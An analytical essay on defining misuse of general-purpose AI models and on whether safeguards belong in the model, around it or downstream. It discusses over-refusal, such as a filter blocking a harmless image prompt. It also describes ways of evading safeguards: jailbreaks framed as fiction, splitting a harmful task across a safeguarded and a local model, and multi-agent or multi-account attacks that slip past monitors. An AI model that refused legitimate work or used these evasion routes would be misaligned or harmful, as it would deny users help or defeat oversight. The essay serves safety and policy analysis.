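# What counts as misuse of a general-purpose AI model, and whether controls on the model should come first

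## What misuse means and where controls can be placed

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and has no single intended purpose. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most people use them to write, program or look things up, but some use them to defraud people, break into computers or make sexual images of real people without their consent. Misuse, in the broad sense, is the use of an AI model to cause harm. Developers, lawmakers and researchers disagree on exactly what counts as misuse and on whether safeguards belong first in the model, around it, or at the point of use.

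The limits of misuse are hard to draw because legitimate and malicious users can make the same request. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which announced a trial scheme to give defenders the company's most capable security tools first, uses the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". That request could come from a programmer who wants to repair a program before criminals find its weak points, or from a criminal who has stolen the code. The model receives the request, the code, any earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, but no proof of who owns the code, whether the owner has agreed to a test, or what the user will do with the list of flaws. The user can add an explanation, but an attacker can type the same one. A capability or answer that helps both legitimate and harmful work is called dual use.

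### Four ways to define misuse

Three cases help distinguish the definitions of misuse. A man asks a model for code to break into a hospital's network, but the code does not work and nobody is harmed. A clinic's office manager asks for a script to delete old files, runs it without reading it, and wipes the patients' records. A student submits an essay written by a model as her own, against her university's rules. The definitions in use fall into four kinds, which classify these cases as follows.

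| Misuse depends on | Failed attack | Careless office manager | Cheating student |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user's intent | misuse | not misuse | depends on whether cheating counts as harm |
| departure from the intended purpose | misuse | not misuse, if the provider offers the model for writing scripts | not misuse, if the provider offers it for writing essays |
| breach of a usage policy | misuse, if the policy covers attempts | depends on the policy | depends on the policy |
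| the type of activity or output | misuse, if the answer contained attack code | not misuse | not misuse, unless coursework is on the list |

Intent is the most familiar test. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and explicitly excludes accidents and incompetent use. This definition excludes the office manager's case but still covers the failed attacker's, because the paper treats harm as a later step than misuse, which other people may still be able to prevent. It calls the whole sequence the Misuse Chain.

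*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It sorts risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. A hostile user calls for access restrictions and monitoring. The paper uses "misalignment" for cases where the AI system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, and "mistake" for cases where the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For mistakes, it recommends ordinary safety engineering such as testing. The office manager's script is closest to a mistake.

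Under the condition about the developer's wishes, the same harmful act is misuse of one company's model but not of a competitor's if only the competitor tolerates it. The condition also doesn't help when the developer is the one doing harm. This is acceptable for Shah and colleagues' purpose, which is to plan a developer's defences against severe harm, but it makes their wording a poor general definition.

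Some researchers count accidents as misuse. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) makes recommendations for the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It borrows the term "misuse case" from computer security and applies it to anything an adversary or an ordinary user might do wrong, whether maliciously or by accident. A program that rejects malformed inputs stops both the attacker and the clumsy user, so a team looking for weak points gains little by separating them. By this definition, the office manager is a misuse case too. The paper acknowledges that other sources define misuse by intent. I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because there is a user whose intent can be examined after an incident but not before release.

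The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, defines misuse by the purpose the provider intended, without reference to harm or the user's intent. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the "intended purpose" of an AI system is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may nonetheless result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The failed attack qualifies, provided that the model was not sold for that purpose. The office manager's and the student's uses probably do not qualify, since providers advertise their models for writing scripts and essays.

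For finished products with a clear job, people can apply this test fairly consistently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, includes coding rules based on the EU terms. The coder states the intended purpose in one clause and then judges the use that led to the harm, whether or not the system worked. A system that worked as designed but served a harmful end counts as misused. Coders must not copy the purpose recorded in incident databases, because in misuse cases that entry is often the misuser's own aim. They also must not judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which the rules treat as a legal question. The method therefore achieves consistency by leaving out foreseeability, which is half of the legal definition. It also starts from harm that has already happened, so it would not cover the failed attack on the hospital.

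The test is hard to apply when a model has no particular job. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace "intended purpose" to European product safety law, where it works well. A manufacturer of geotextiles, the synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain soil, must meet one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Nothing comparable exists for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Boine and Rolnick were writing about a draft of the Act, and compared the late addition of rules for general-purpose systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. But its definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse still refer to AI systems, the products that companies build on models, and Article 3 does not separately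 define misuse of a model.

A provider of a general-purpose system can define misuse too narrowly or too broadly. If it says the system's purpose is almost anything, hardly any use counts as misuse. If it lists exclusions, it can turn an awkward use into misuse by adding a line to its terms. Providers have an incentive to do so. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some were already excluding high-risk uses, for which the Act sets special requirements, to limit their exposure.

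Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the examples and marketing suggest otherwise. This is a sensible rule for deciding who must comply with what, but it is strange as a definition of misuse. The guidelines define misuse as falling outside the intended purpose, so a use that a company forbids in its terms may still count as intended, and therefore not as misuse.

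If misuse is defined as a breach of terms, what counts as misuse depends on the provider's usage policy, which is part of the customer contract and sets out what people may do with the model. In a hypothetical example from Bertuzzi's article, Microsoft bans the use of its assistant Copilot for filtering job applications, but a company's employee screens CVs with it anyway. This is misuse under the policy, regardless of the employee's intent or whether any applicant is harmed. Separately, under EU law, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's legal duties, perhaps without noticing.

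A provider can apply a policy without knowing what a user intends, and can enforce it by closing an account. But a policy applies only to one provider at one time. The student breaches it only if the provider has banned academic dishonesty, because her university's rule binds her and not the provider. If the provider rewrites the policy, a use that was acceptable in the spring can become misuse in the autumn. A rise in the misuse a company reports may therefore come from a new clause rather than a change in what users do.

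Misuse can also be defined by public law instead of a contract. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a phone for their user, counts a user's goal as misuse if and only if the outcome of achieving it would violate at least one regulation in a chosen set. The researchers chose this wording to keep their labels unambiguous. Under this definition, a failed attack is still misuse if its success would have violated a regulation. The office manager's goal is not misuse, because removing old files would have broken no law, even if the actual result did. Whether the student's goal is misuse depends on whether the set includes a law against cheating. The researchers drew on 6 laws and administrative regulations and 34 officially disclosed sources, and another country's regulations would give different labels.

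The last kind of definition depends only on what the answer contains, not on the person asking. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get round unjust or absurd rules, uses this kind of definition to exclude requests that are dangerous for other reasons. Its test is whether someone could use the knowledge in a helpful answer to cause harm in a completely different context. Its list includes weapons, controlled drugs, software exploits, money laundering, lock-breaking, biological agents and forged documents. Strictly, this test identifies dual-use knowledge rather than misuse, so it puts a programmer repairing her own code in the same category as a thief. But it is the only one of these tests that a machine can apply using the text alone, which makes it attractive to anyone building an automatic safeguard.

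All four approaches leave someone to decide what harm is, or which activities belong on the list. Anderljung and Hazell call harm "value-laden" and misuse a contentious and political concept, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would probably see as harmful. Beyond such cases people soon disagree, and persuasion is one example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,190 participants in which conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. In another, with 8,221 participants, AI-written political propaganda shifted opinion by 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Most people would consider only the propaganda to be misuse. Yet the report notes that researchers disagree on how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and that attempts to suppress manipulation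 would probably also mean losing some educational and commercial uses.

### Where a control can act

The definitions call for different evidence, which becomes available at different times, so what a control can achieve depends a good deal on when it acts. Attack code is visible in the model's answer. The provider may already have a record of a user's permission to test a network. A user's intent may become clear only after weeks of activity, or in a police investigation.

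The earliest place to put a control is the training data. A developer can remove material before the model learns from it, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. *Position* (2026), which warns that the methods for making models safe could also serve censors, points out that a model cannot produce information absent from this first stage of training unless someone supplies it later, through further training or in the prompt. Filtering is also the most expensive control to change, because the developer has to train the model again from scratch. It applies to every user, so researchers who need the removed material lose it too.

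Refusal training comes next. A freshly trained language model continues text and has no settled habit of declining anything, so the developer trains it further. In the method that Boine and Rolnick describe, the model produces several answers, people reward the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. If people consistently prefer a refusal over a bomb recipe, the model learns a tendency to refuse, but it usually keeps the underlying knowledge. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that exploits this to get a model to do what its safeguards should block, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Shah and colleagues would ideally like to remove a dangerous capability altogether, but they report that this has proved technically hard to achieve and may damage too many beneficial uses.

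Once the model is in service, the provider can add a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. The classifier typically scores how likely harm is, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests (false positives). For example, Anderljung and Hazell found in 2023 that DALL-E 2 would not draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". They also mention that anyone running an early version of the image model Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter by deleting a few lines of code.

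A classifier may judge one message at a time, while monitoring can cover what an account does over days or months. This matters because ten questions that each look harmless can add up to a plan. The drawback of monitoring accounts is that suspicion raised by one task may affect everything else the customer does. OpenAI said in its developer documentation, *Cyber Safety*, that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

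Access controls let a provider use facts from outside the conversation. The provider can check identities, keep its most capable model for vetted customers, or release the model in stages. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* describes a scheme for authorised defensive work on systems that customers own, operate or have explicit permission to test. The request to find vulnerabilities included no such information about ownership or permission. Vetting cannot establish what a customer will do later, and OpenAI still applies its usage policies and other safeguards to the customers it admits.

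Other defences are downstream of the model and work where the harm would occur, regardless of which model the attacker used, if any. Spam filters catch fraudulent emails, software patches close the holes that attackers look for, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. Anderljung and Hazell cite an older precedent in export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which mostly restrict chemicals and their precursors rather than information about toxicity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, also recommends measures across society as a complement to technical safeguards against biological misuse.

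Punishment comes last, so it can draw on the fullest evidence, including evidence of intent. It may deter others, but it comes too late to protect the first victim. It also requires a suspect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that investigators have trouble tracing AI-generated content to the person who made it, especially when that person ran an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

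### What "model-level" and "first" can mean

Engineers and lawyers mean different things by model-level controls. In the technical sense, a model-level control sits in the trained parameters, or weights. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from an AI governance research institute, puts data filtering and post-training techniques at the model level, monitoring and access control at the deployment level, and pre-release tests at a governance level. Shah and colleagues draw much the same line, though they use "system level" for what the provider does around the model. Not all researchers divide controls this way, and Anderljung and Hazell include content filters and limits on who gets access among their "interventions aimed at AI models."

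A rule is model-level in the legal sense when its duties attach to the model regardless of how it is used. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A provider can meet a model-level duty with controls that leave the weights unchanged. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the safety measures that the EU's Code of Practice for these providers gives as examples, which include filtering the training data and training the model to refuse, but also filtering its inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. Conversely, a ban on a single use may lead a developer to retrain its model. Someone can therefore favour regulating models without taking a position on where the safeguards should go.

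"First" is also ambiguous, because it can mean earliest in time or most important. Shah and colleagues write that "mitigations start at the model level", and their scheme then adds monitoring and access restrictions as further layers. This describes the order in which a developer assembles its defences and does not rank them by importance. Even the earliest mitigations come after Google DeepMind has tested whether the model has a dangerous capability.

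"First" can also mean highest in priority, either the control that deserves the most effort or the one people should rely on if they cannot have them all. Anderljung and Hazell's order of priority is nearly the reverse of the order in time. Restrictions on what a model can do, or on who may use it, act early but risk reducing legitimate use more than misuse. Anderljung and Hazell therefore want them only where other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. Under those conditions, the priority may be the spam filter for an ordinary fraudulent email and the model for a novel toxin. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) makes the choice less stark, since it finds that every current technique has flaws but that layers of them protect much better. Budgets and engineers' time are limited, so someone still has to decide which layer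 to strengthen next.

Finally, "first" can mean first to become a legal duty. In the EU, bans on particular practices took effect in February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses will follow in December 2027 and August 2028. Some controls on use therefore came before the controls on models, while others will come years later. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards bodies had not delivered the technical standards on time, so the order is weak evidence of what legislators thought most urgent.

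## The phishing email: can a model recognise misuse without the context?

A phishing email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment, or handing over a password. Language models write such emails fluently, which made phishing one of the early worries about chatbots. It is a good test of refusal training because the harm is obvious but the text often looks harmless. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They used phishing to argue against the assumption that a developer can make a model safe by studying and adjusting the model alone.

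### An ordinary email with a malicious link

A typical phishing email tells an employee that a project deadline is near and that she must open a document to finish her part. Colleagues send each other such messages every day. The malicious part is the web page behind the link or the file attached to the message, and the attacker doesn't need to show the model either one. He can ask for a short deadline reminder with a gap for a link, then add the link himself. An honest project manager might type the same request. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a developer could make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all, which would also block marketing and much ordinary office work.

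They accept that models help phishers. In their small-scale tests, language models used publicly available information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. They do not blame jailbreaks, whose underlying weaknesses developers may eventually fix. The attacker who asks for a deadline reminder has no safeguard to get past, because the model is meant to write reminders. Stronger refusal training would affect him only if it also made the model refuse the project manager who makes the same request.

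The essay applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. In 2024 it argued that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts for a would-be terrorist were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting himself, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with those steps, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general. The model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of giving a terrorist no help.

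The essay's third example is disinformation. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. The essay cites research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. The essay also counts cheating on homework as misuse, though not malicious misuse, and here too the model cannot tell whether a task is coursework.

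Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual material depicting children is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse to produce it without knowing the context, and they consider it important to train models to do so. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. At first they also included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot check consent. A note added to the essay now treats such images as an example of the rule that misuse depends on context. A model can avoid producing non-consensual nudes only by refusing to produce any nudes. They think it is worth refusing all nudes for this reason, but not worth refusing all emails to prevent phishing.

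This correction appears only in a footnote, but it changes the argument. If a blanket refusal can be right for nudes, a lack of context does not settle whether a model should refuse. The answer also depends on how much good and harm the refused requests would have done.

For phishing, the essay recommends defences at the places where attackers use the model's text. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses can check the link, which the model never received, and they work equally well on emails written by people. The provider of a closed model can also review accounts after the fact. By then, an account may have made hundreds of queries, which give an analyst far more evidence than one does, and a real attack that used the model's text may have shown what the user intended. The essay acknowledges that developers had published almost nothing about how well such reviews worked.

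Defences outside the model also shift the burden to other people. Once any video might be AI-generated, everyone who watches one has to judge whether it is real. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers, who profit from the good uses, have a moral responsibility to bear part of this burden, but see no legal way to make them do so.

### Useless or only insufficient?

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law in the newsletter Jural Networks, answered the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He says the essay makes a number of important points and some incorrect ones. He holds that safety is sometimes a model property in a practical sense, because intervening on the model sometimes makes sense. Other interventions belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use it. He writes that deciding which is best takes skill and careful consideration,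 and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is not useless, and they want defences against misuse to sit "primarily" outside the model, which leaves room for some inside it. O'Keefe does not claim that a model can identify the phisher. They differ in that Narayanan and Kapoor treat useful model-level controls as exceptions to a rule, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

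The missing-context argument supports O'Keefe's more modest conclusion, because it assumes a careful attacker. Many attackers are careless, and some will explicitly ask for a phishing email or for a copy of a particular bank's password warning. A model can refuse these requests with little effect on other users. The essay's statement about bioengineering also sets a very high standard, because it is about what a model must refuse in order to "be sure" that it gives no help. A safeguard that stops half of all attackers fails that standard but may still be worth having.

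The text of a phishing email may also contain more evidence than the essay allows. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a test in which five language models judged the intention behind 20 emails from the text alone. Five were ordinary spam, five came from human phishing experts, five from the researchers' own AI tool, and five were legitimate marketing emails. The researchers called the results promising, but the sample is far too small to settle the matter. A detector that wrongly flagged 45% of legitimate emails would still classify all five legitimate ones correctly about one time in twenty. The models also judged finished emails, while a model asked to write a deadline reminder may have much less evidence.

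Moving a safeguard out of the model does not necessarily supply the missing facts. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) compares safeguards by where they get their context. Unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model, uses no context and so treats every user alike. Refusal training and separate classifiers infer context from the conversation, where the user can make it up. A classifier that checks the deadline reminder has no more information about the link than the model that wrote the reminder. Recommending controls "outside the model" is therefore too vague, because a control has to be where someone has the relevant facts, which for a phishing email means the inbox or the account's history.

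Wybitul proposes using information about users that they cannot supply just by typing it. A classifier would sort the model's answers into risk categories such as advanced virology, and the system would release answers in each category only to people with matching credentials, such as a confirmed affiliation with a research institution. This could work for virology, where few people need the advanced answers and most of them have an employer who can vouch for them. It would do little about phishing, because almost anyone may have a good reason to send a reminder and the scheme deliberately leaves everyday requests unverified.

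For some outputs, context should make no difference. In *Position*, a February 2026 paper on capability control, Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish alignment, which often depends on context, from hard limits that apply to everybody. They would forbid detailed operational guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever the context, so an attacker would gain nothing by presenting his request as a biology lesson. The missing-context argument therefore does not apply to this part of the bioengineering example, and a model can refuse the most dangerous instructions without refusing all of biology.

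Attackers can get round a hard limit by asking for the information in pieces. In Wybitul's example, a model should clearly refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection, so the attacker instead asks a series of technical questions, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might well ask the same thing. The attacker still has to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together, and a novice may not. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves count dual-use knowledge among the unsolved problems.

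### Agents that can see the link

In the essay's example, a person asks a model for some text and uses it elsewhere. An agent, a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools, may read a folder of files, open websites and work on one task for hours. If an attacker asks a single agent to run a whole phishing campaign, the agent builds the fake login page, writes the email that links to it and sends it to the victims. The agent then produces the malicious content itself, so the essay's central premise fails.

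An attacker can keep a model from recognising misuse by dividing the task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who has access to a strong model with safeguards and runs a weaker model on his own computer. He splits the harmful task into parts that each look harmless, has the strong model do the difficult parts, and uses the weak one to combine the results. The paper argues that no defender can detect this from individual prompts, so the provider has to retain information across a user's separate conversations.

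Tracking each account's history separately is not enough if an attacker opens several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes a monitor that gathers evidence across accounts while they are in use. It groups related conversations, and when a group reaches a threshold, a language model examines them together for signs of a coordinated attack. Most harmless users should notice little delay, because this slower check runs only after the threshold is reached.

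Agents can also divide the work among themselves. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that gives each part of a task to a different sub-agent. Each sub-agent receives its instructions as if from a user, and no single record reveals the harmful purpose, but the combined records do. A company that runs all the agents can merge their records chronologically and examine them together. If the attacker uses agents from three companies, no company has the complete record.

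Extra context also makes the monitor's job harder, because there is more to read. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors on agents that operate a computer. The monitors typically succeeded on 65% to 85% of the computer tasks, which the researchers considered too unreliable for a standalone safeguard. All four monitors did better on common malicious prompts. Results improved when the monitor summarised individual interactions and then combined the summaries into a report on the overall pattern, and the newer of two monitoring models gained more from this. Current monitors are therefore probably better than these figures suggest, but the weaker results on computer tasks suggest that a model with access to the files may not recognise what they are for.

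Some of the context an agent sees may also be false. A forged letter of permission in a project folder is hardly better evidence than a sentence in the prompt claiming permission. Agents weaken the argument that a model lacks context most when an attacker hands over the whole job, and hardly at all when he asks for one paragraph at a time. But splitting up the job makes more work for the attacker, who has to plan the split and assemble the results himself or with a weaker model. The most promising responses are reviews of whole accounts and groups of accounts, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected detection to be easier.

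### Weighing harm averted against use lost

Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that a phishing email is hard to tell from a marketing email. They asked how much harm a control prevents relative to the legitimate use it blocks, and at what stage of an attack it would work best. They did not conclude that the model is the wrong place for a control.

Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain divides an attack into stages. The attacker first needs capabilities, only some of which come from AI. A phisher needs the text, but also a list of addresses, a way to send mail and a fake login page. He then carries out the misuse, which does harm when a victim types in her password. Afterwards others can respond, for example by prosecuting him or refunding the victim. Society can intervene on the capabilities, on the harm or in the response. Anderljung and Hazell expect later interventions to affect fewer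 innocent people, because more facts are available by then.

The response stage can also give companies a reason to act earlier. A US law allows cardholders to dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which encourages banks to invest in security. This partly answers the question of who should pay for downstream defences, although the cost falls on the banks rather than the model's developers.

Almost every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as the product of two ratios:

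value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

"Uses" here means legitimate uses. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total good from legitimate use, before any intervention. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm the intervention prevents divided by the share of that good it removes. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the good lost. If the result is above 1, the intervention's benefit outweighs its damage.

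The paper's verbal definition of targetedness inverts its equation. Anderljung and Hazell describe dividing the percentage fall in the value of use by the percentage fall in harm. For a filter that removes 99% of the harm from use and 1% of its value, this gives about 0.01, while the equation gives 99. Elsewhere they describe a high ratio as desirable, so they must have intended the equation, and the calculations below use it.

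Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are misuse. Its classifier catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests. It therefore blocks 99 misuses and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Because legitimate requests are so much more common, fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked requests are misuse, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time about both kinds.

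Suppose for now that a block prevents all the harm of a misuse and destroys all the value of a legitimate use. The provider blocks 101 legitimate uses for each misuse it stops, because 9,999 divided by 99 is 101. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if an average misuse does more than 101 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. If the provider cuts the false positive rate to 0.01%, the classifier wrongly blocks only about 100 requests, and the threshold falls to about 1.01.

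| Safeguard | Misuses stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Blocking pays if an average misuse does more harm than an average use does good by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| catches 99%, with 1% false positives | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| catches 99%, with 0.01% false positives | 99 | about 100 | about 1.01 |
| refuses every request | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The bottom row puts the essay's objection in numbers. If a model cannot tell phishing from other email at all, any refusal rule catches the same share of both. Blocking one request in ten at random would stop 10 misuses and 99,990 legitimate uses, and the threshold would again be 9,999. The targetedness ratio is then 1, and refusal is worthwhile only if phishing does more harm in total than all the other emails do good. The missing-context argument is therefore a claim that targetedness is close to 1 for phishing, which researchers can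 test.

The same formula explains the essay's exceptions. Sexual material depicting children has no legitimate use, so refusing to generate it is worthwhile however rare such requests are. The model cannot tell which nudes are non-consensual, but that exception evidently rests on a judgement that the harm they do outweighs the value of the rest.

The table also suggests that engineers should focus on reducing false positives. Cutting them a hundredfold lowers the first threshold a hundredfold, while raising the share of misuses caught from 99% to 100% lowers it only from 101 to just under 100. A provider that makes its classifier flag more requests to catch a few more attackers may therefore do more harm than good. The rarity of misuse matters just as much. If only 10 of the million requests were misuse, the first threshold would rise to about 1,010.

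Blocking a request seldom prevents all of the harm or removes all of the value to legitimate users. If half of the attackers get the same text elsewhere, blocking prevents only half the harm, and the threshold doubles from 101 to 202. If a legitimate user can rephrase her request and loses only a tenth of its value, the threshold falls to about 10. Researchers would have to measure both effects, which may differ a good deal between an open chatbot and a specialised tool.

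The harm of an average misuse is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose a legitimate email is worth $1 to the person requesting it, and one phishing email in 1,000 costs its victim $5,000. A request for one phishing email then does $5 of harm on average, so the classifier with 0.01% false positives would be worth using, but the one with 1% would not. If the attacker sends the same text to 1,000 people, one request does $5,000 of harm, and both classifiers are worth using. Refusing every email still isn't worthwhile, because $5,000 is below the $9,999 threshold. The essay is right about blanket refusal in both cases, but its argument doesn't show whether refusing only the emails a classifier flags would be worthwhile.

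### Phishing compared with toxin design

Anderljung and Hazell consider this calculation alongside their three conditions for restricting capabilities: defences at later stages are weak, the potential harm is large, and the restriction is targeted. Their toxin example comes much closer to meeting these conditions than phishing does.

In 2021 two researchers used MegaSyn, a machine-learning program that proposes new molecules for drug discovery. MegaSyn normally rewards molecules for expected biological activity and penalises them for expected toxicity. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead by changing a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1, then ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It produced more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents such as VX. These were computer predictions, and an attacker would still have had to make and spread the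 substance.

A chemical attack could cause severe harm, and later defences against it are weak because an attacker can choose among a vast number of targets and punishment comes after people have died. A provider that keeps the program on its own servers can also apply a targeted restriction. It can withhold molecules above a chosen level of predicted toxicity, run an approval process for researchers who need them to develop countermeasures, and log who received what. This filter can work without knowing the user's intent because it acts on a property of the molecule, whereas a deadline reminder has no property that a filter could use in this way.

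Phishing meets the same conditions poorly. Email providers already have fairly good defences at a later stage. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filters. A single phishing email usually does limited harm, although Anderljung and Hazell warn that spear phishing, which targets a chosen person, has led to some very damaging attacks. A model that refused to write phishing emails would also refuse to write many marketing emails.

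They still want some mild controls on models that can write phishing emails. A provider could offer its most advanced models only through its own service, log suspicious requests, and investigate or restrict users who keep producing text that could be used for phishing. This interferes little with legitimate use, since an investigation need not block anybody's email. They add that such checks work best if the provider keeps the details secret, just as speed cameras work best if drivers do not know where they are. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the checks are fair or effective.

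Anderljung and Hazell also hoped that tools for identifying AI-written text would help the defences later in the chain. An early classifier from OpenAI recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Without accounting for any difference in effects, its targetedness ratio is therefore about 2.9, compared with 99 for the invented classifier above. Even a perfect detector of AI text could not identify phishing, because honest marketers use language models too.

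The toxin example is weaker support for controls inside the model than it first appears. The proposed filter and log leave the program unchanged, so in engineering terms they are deployment-level controls. MegaSyn's makers also built it from public data and software, and an attacker who did the same would avoid the provider altogether. Anderljung and Hazell accept that such attackers exist but argue that it is still worth reducing their number. They think measures outside AI, such as requiring chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders, probably matter even more. MegaSyn is also a specialised tool with an explicit score for toxicity, whereas a general-purpose chatbot receives chemistry questions in ordinary language, and many of them resemble a student's.

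### Estimating the risk that safeguards leave

The tradeoff formula requires a figure for how much harm a safeguard prevents. The share of bad requests it catches is a poor substitute, because an attacker who fails can try a different wording minutes later. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how long a safeguard delays an attacker. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could seriously help a novice cause large-scale harm.

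They had a practical reason to work on this in 2025. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to its threshold for high risk, and Anthropic had activated stricter safeguards for its latest release. Both companies were preparing to rely on safeguards to stop malicious users from getting dangerous help. These preparations fit poorly with the essay's 2024 view that a model's information about pathogens adds little to what is already on the internet.

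The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that represent the route to harm they fear. It then pays a red team, a group of people who attack the safeguards on its behalf, to get useful answers to these requests. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that red teams cannot tell a developer whether someone can misuse its model, because the answer is always yes. The red team in the safety case instead measures how long misuse takes. Each member's results form a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled, with each answer graded from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

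The safeguards in the example include refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on requests and answers, account bans, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The developer tests bans separately, since a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. During the main test, the developer tells members when they would have lost an account and increases their time by the delay a ban would cause. The result measures the safeguards together, so it does not separate the delay caused by the model from the delay caused by the controls around it.

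An "uplift model" then converts the delay into risk. (It is a set of equations, not an AI model.) Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected damage per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how the time that attackers are willing to spend varies among them. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. The printed equation for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a slip, because the paper defines a separate curve for attackers who have no assistant.

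Safeguards enter the calculation by stretching the attacker's timetable. Say that he makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model, and that evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days. If p is now his chance of success with the unprotected model and g his chance with the protected one, then

g(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q).

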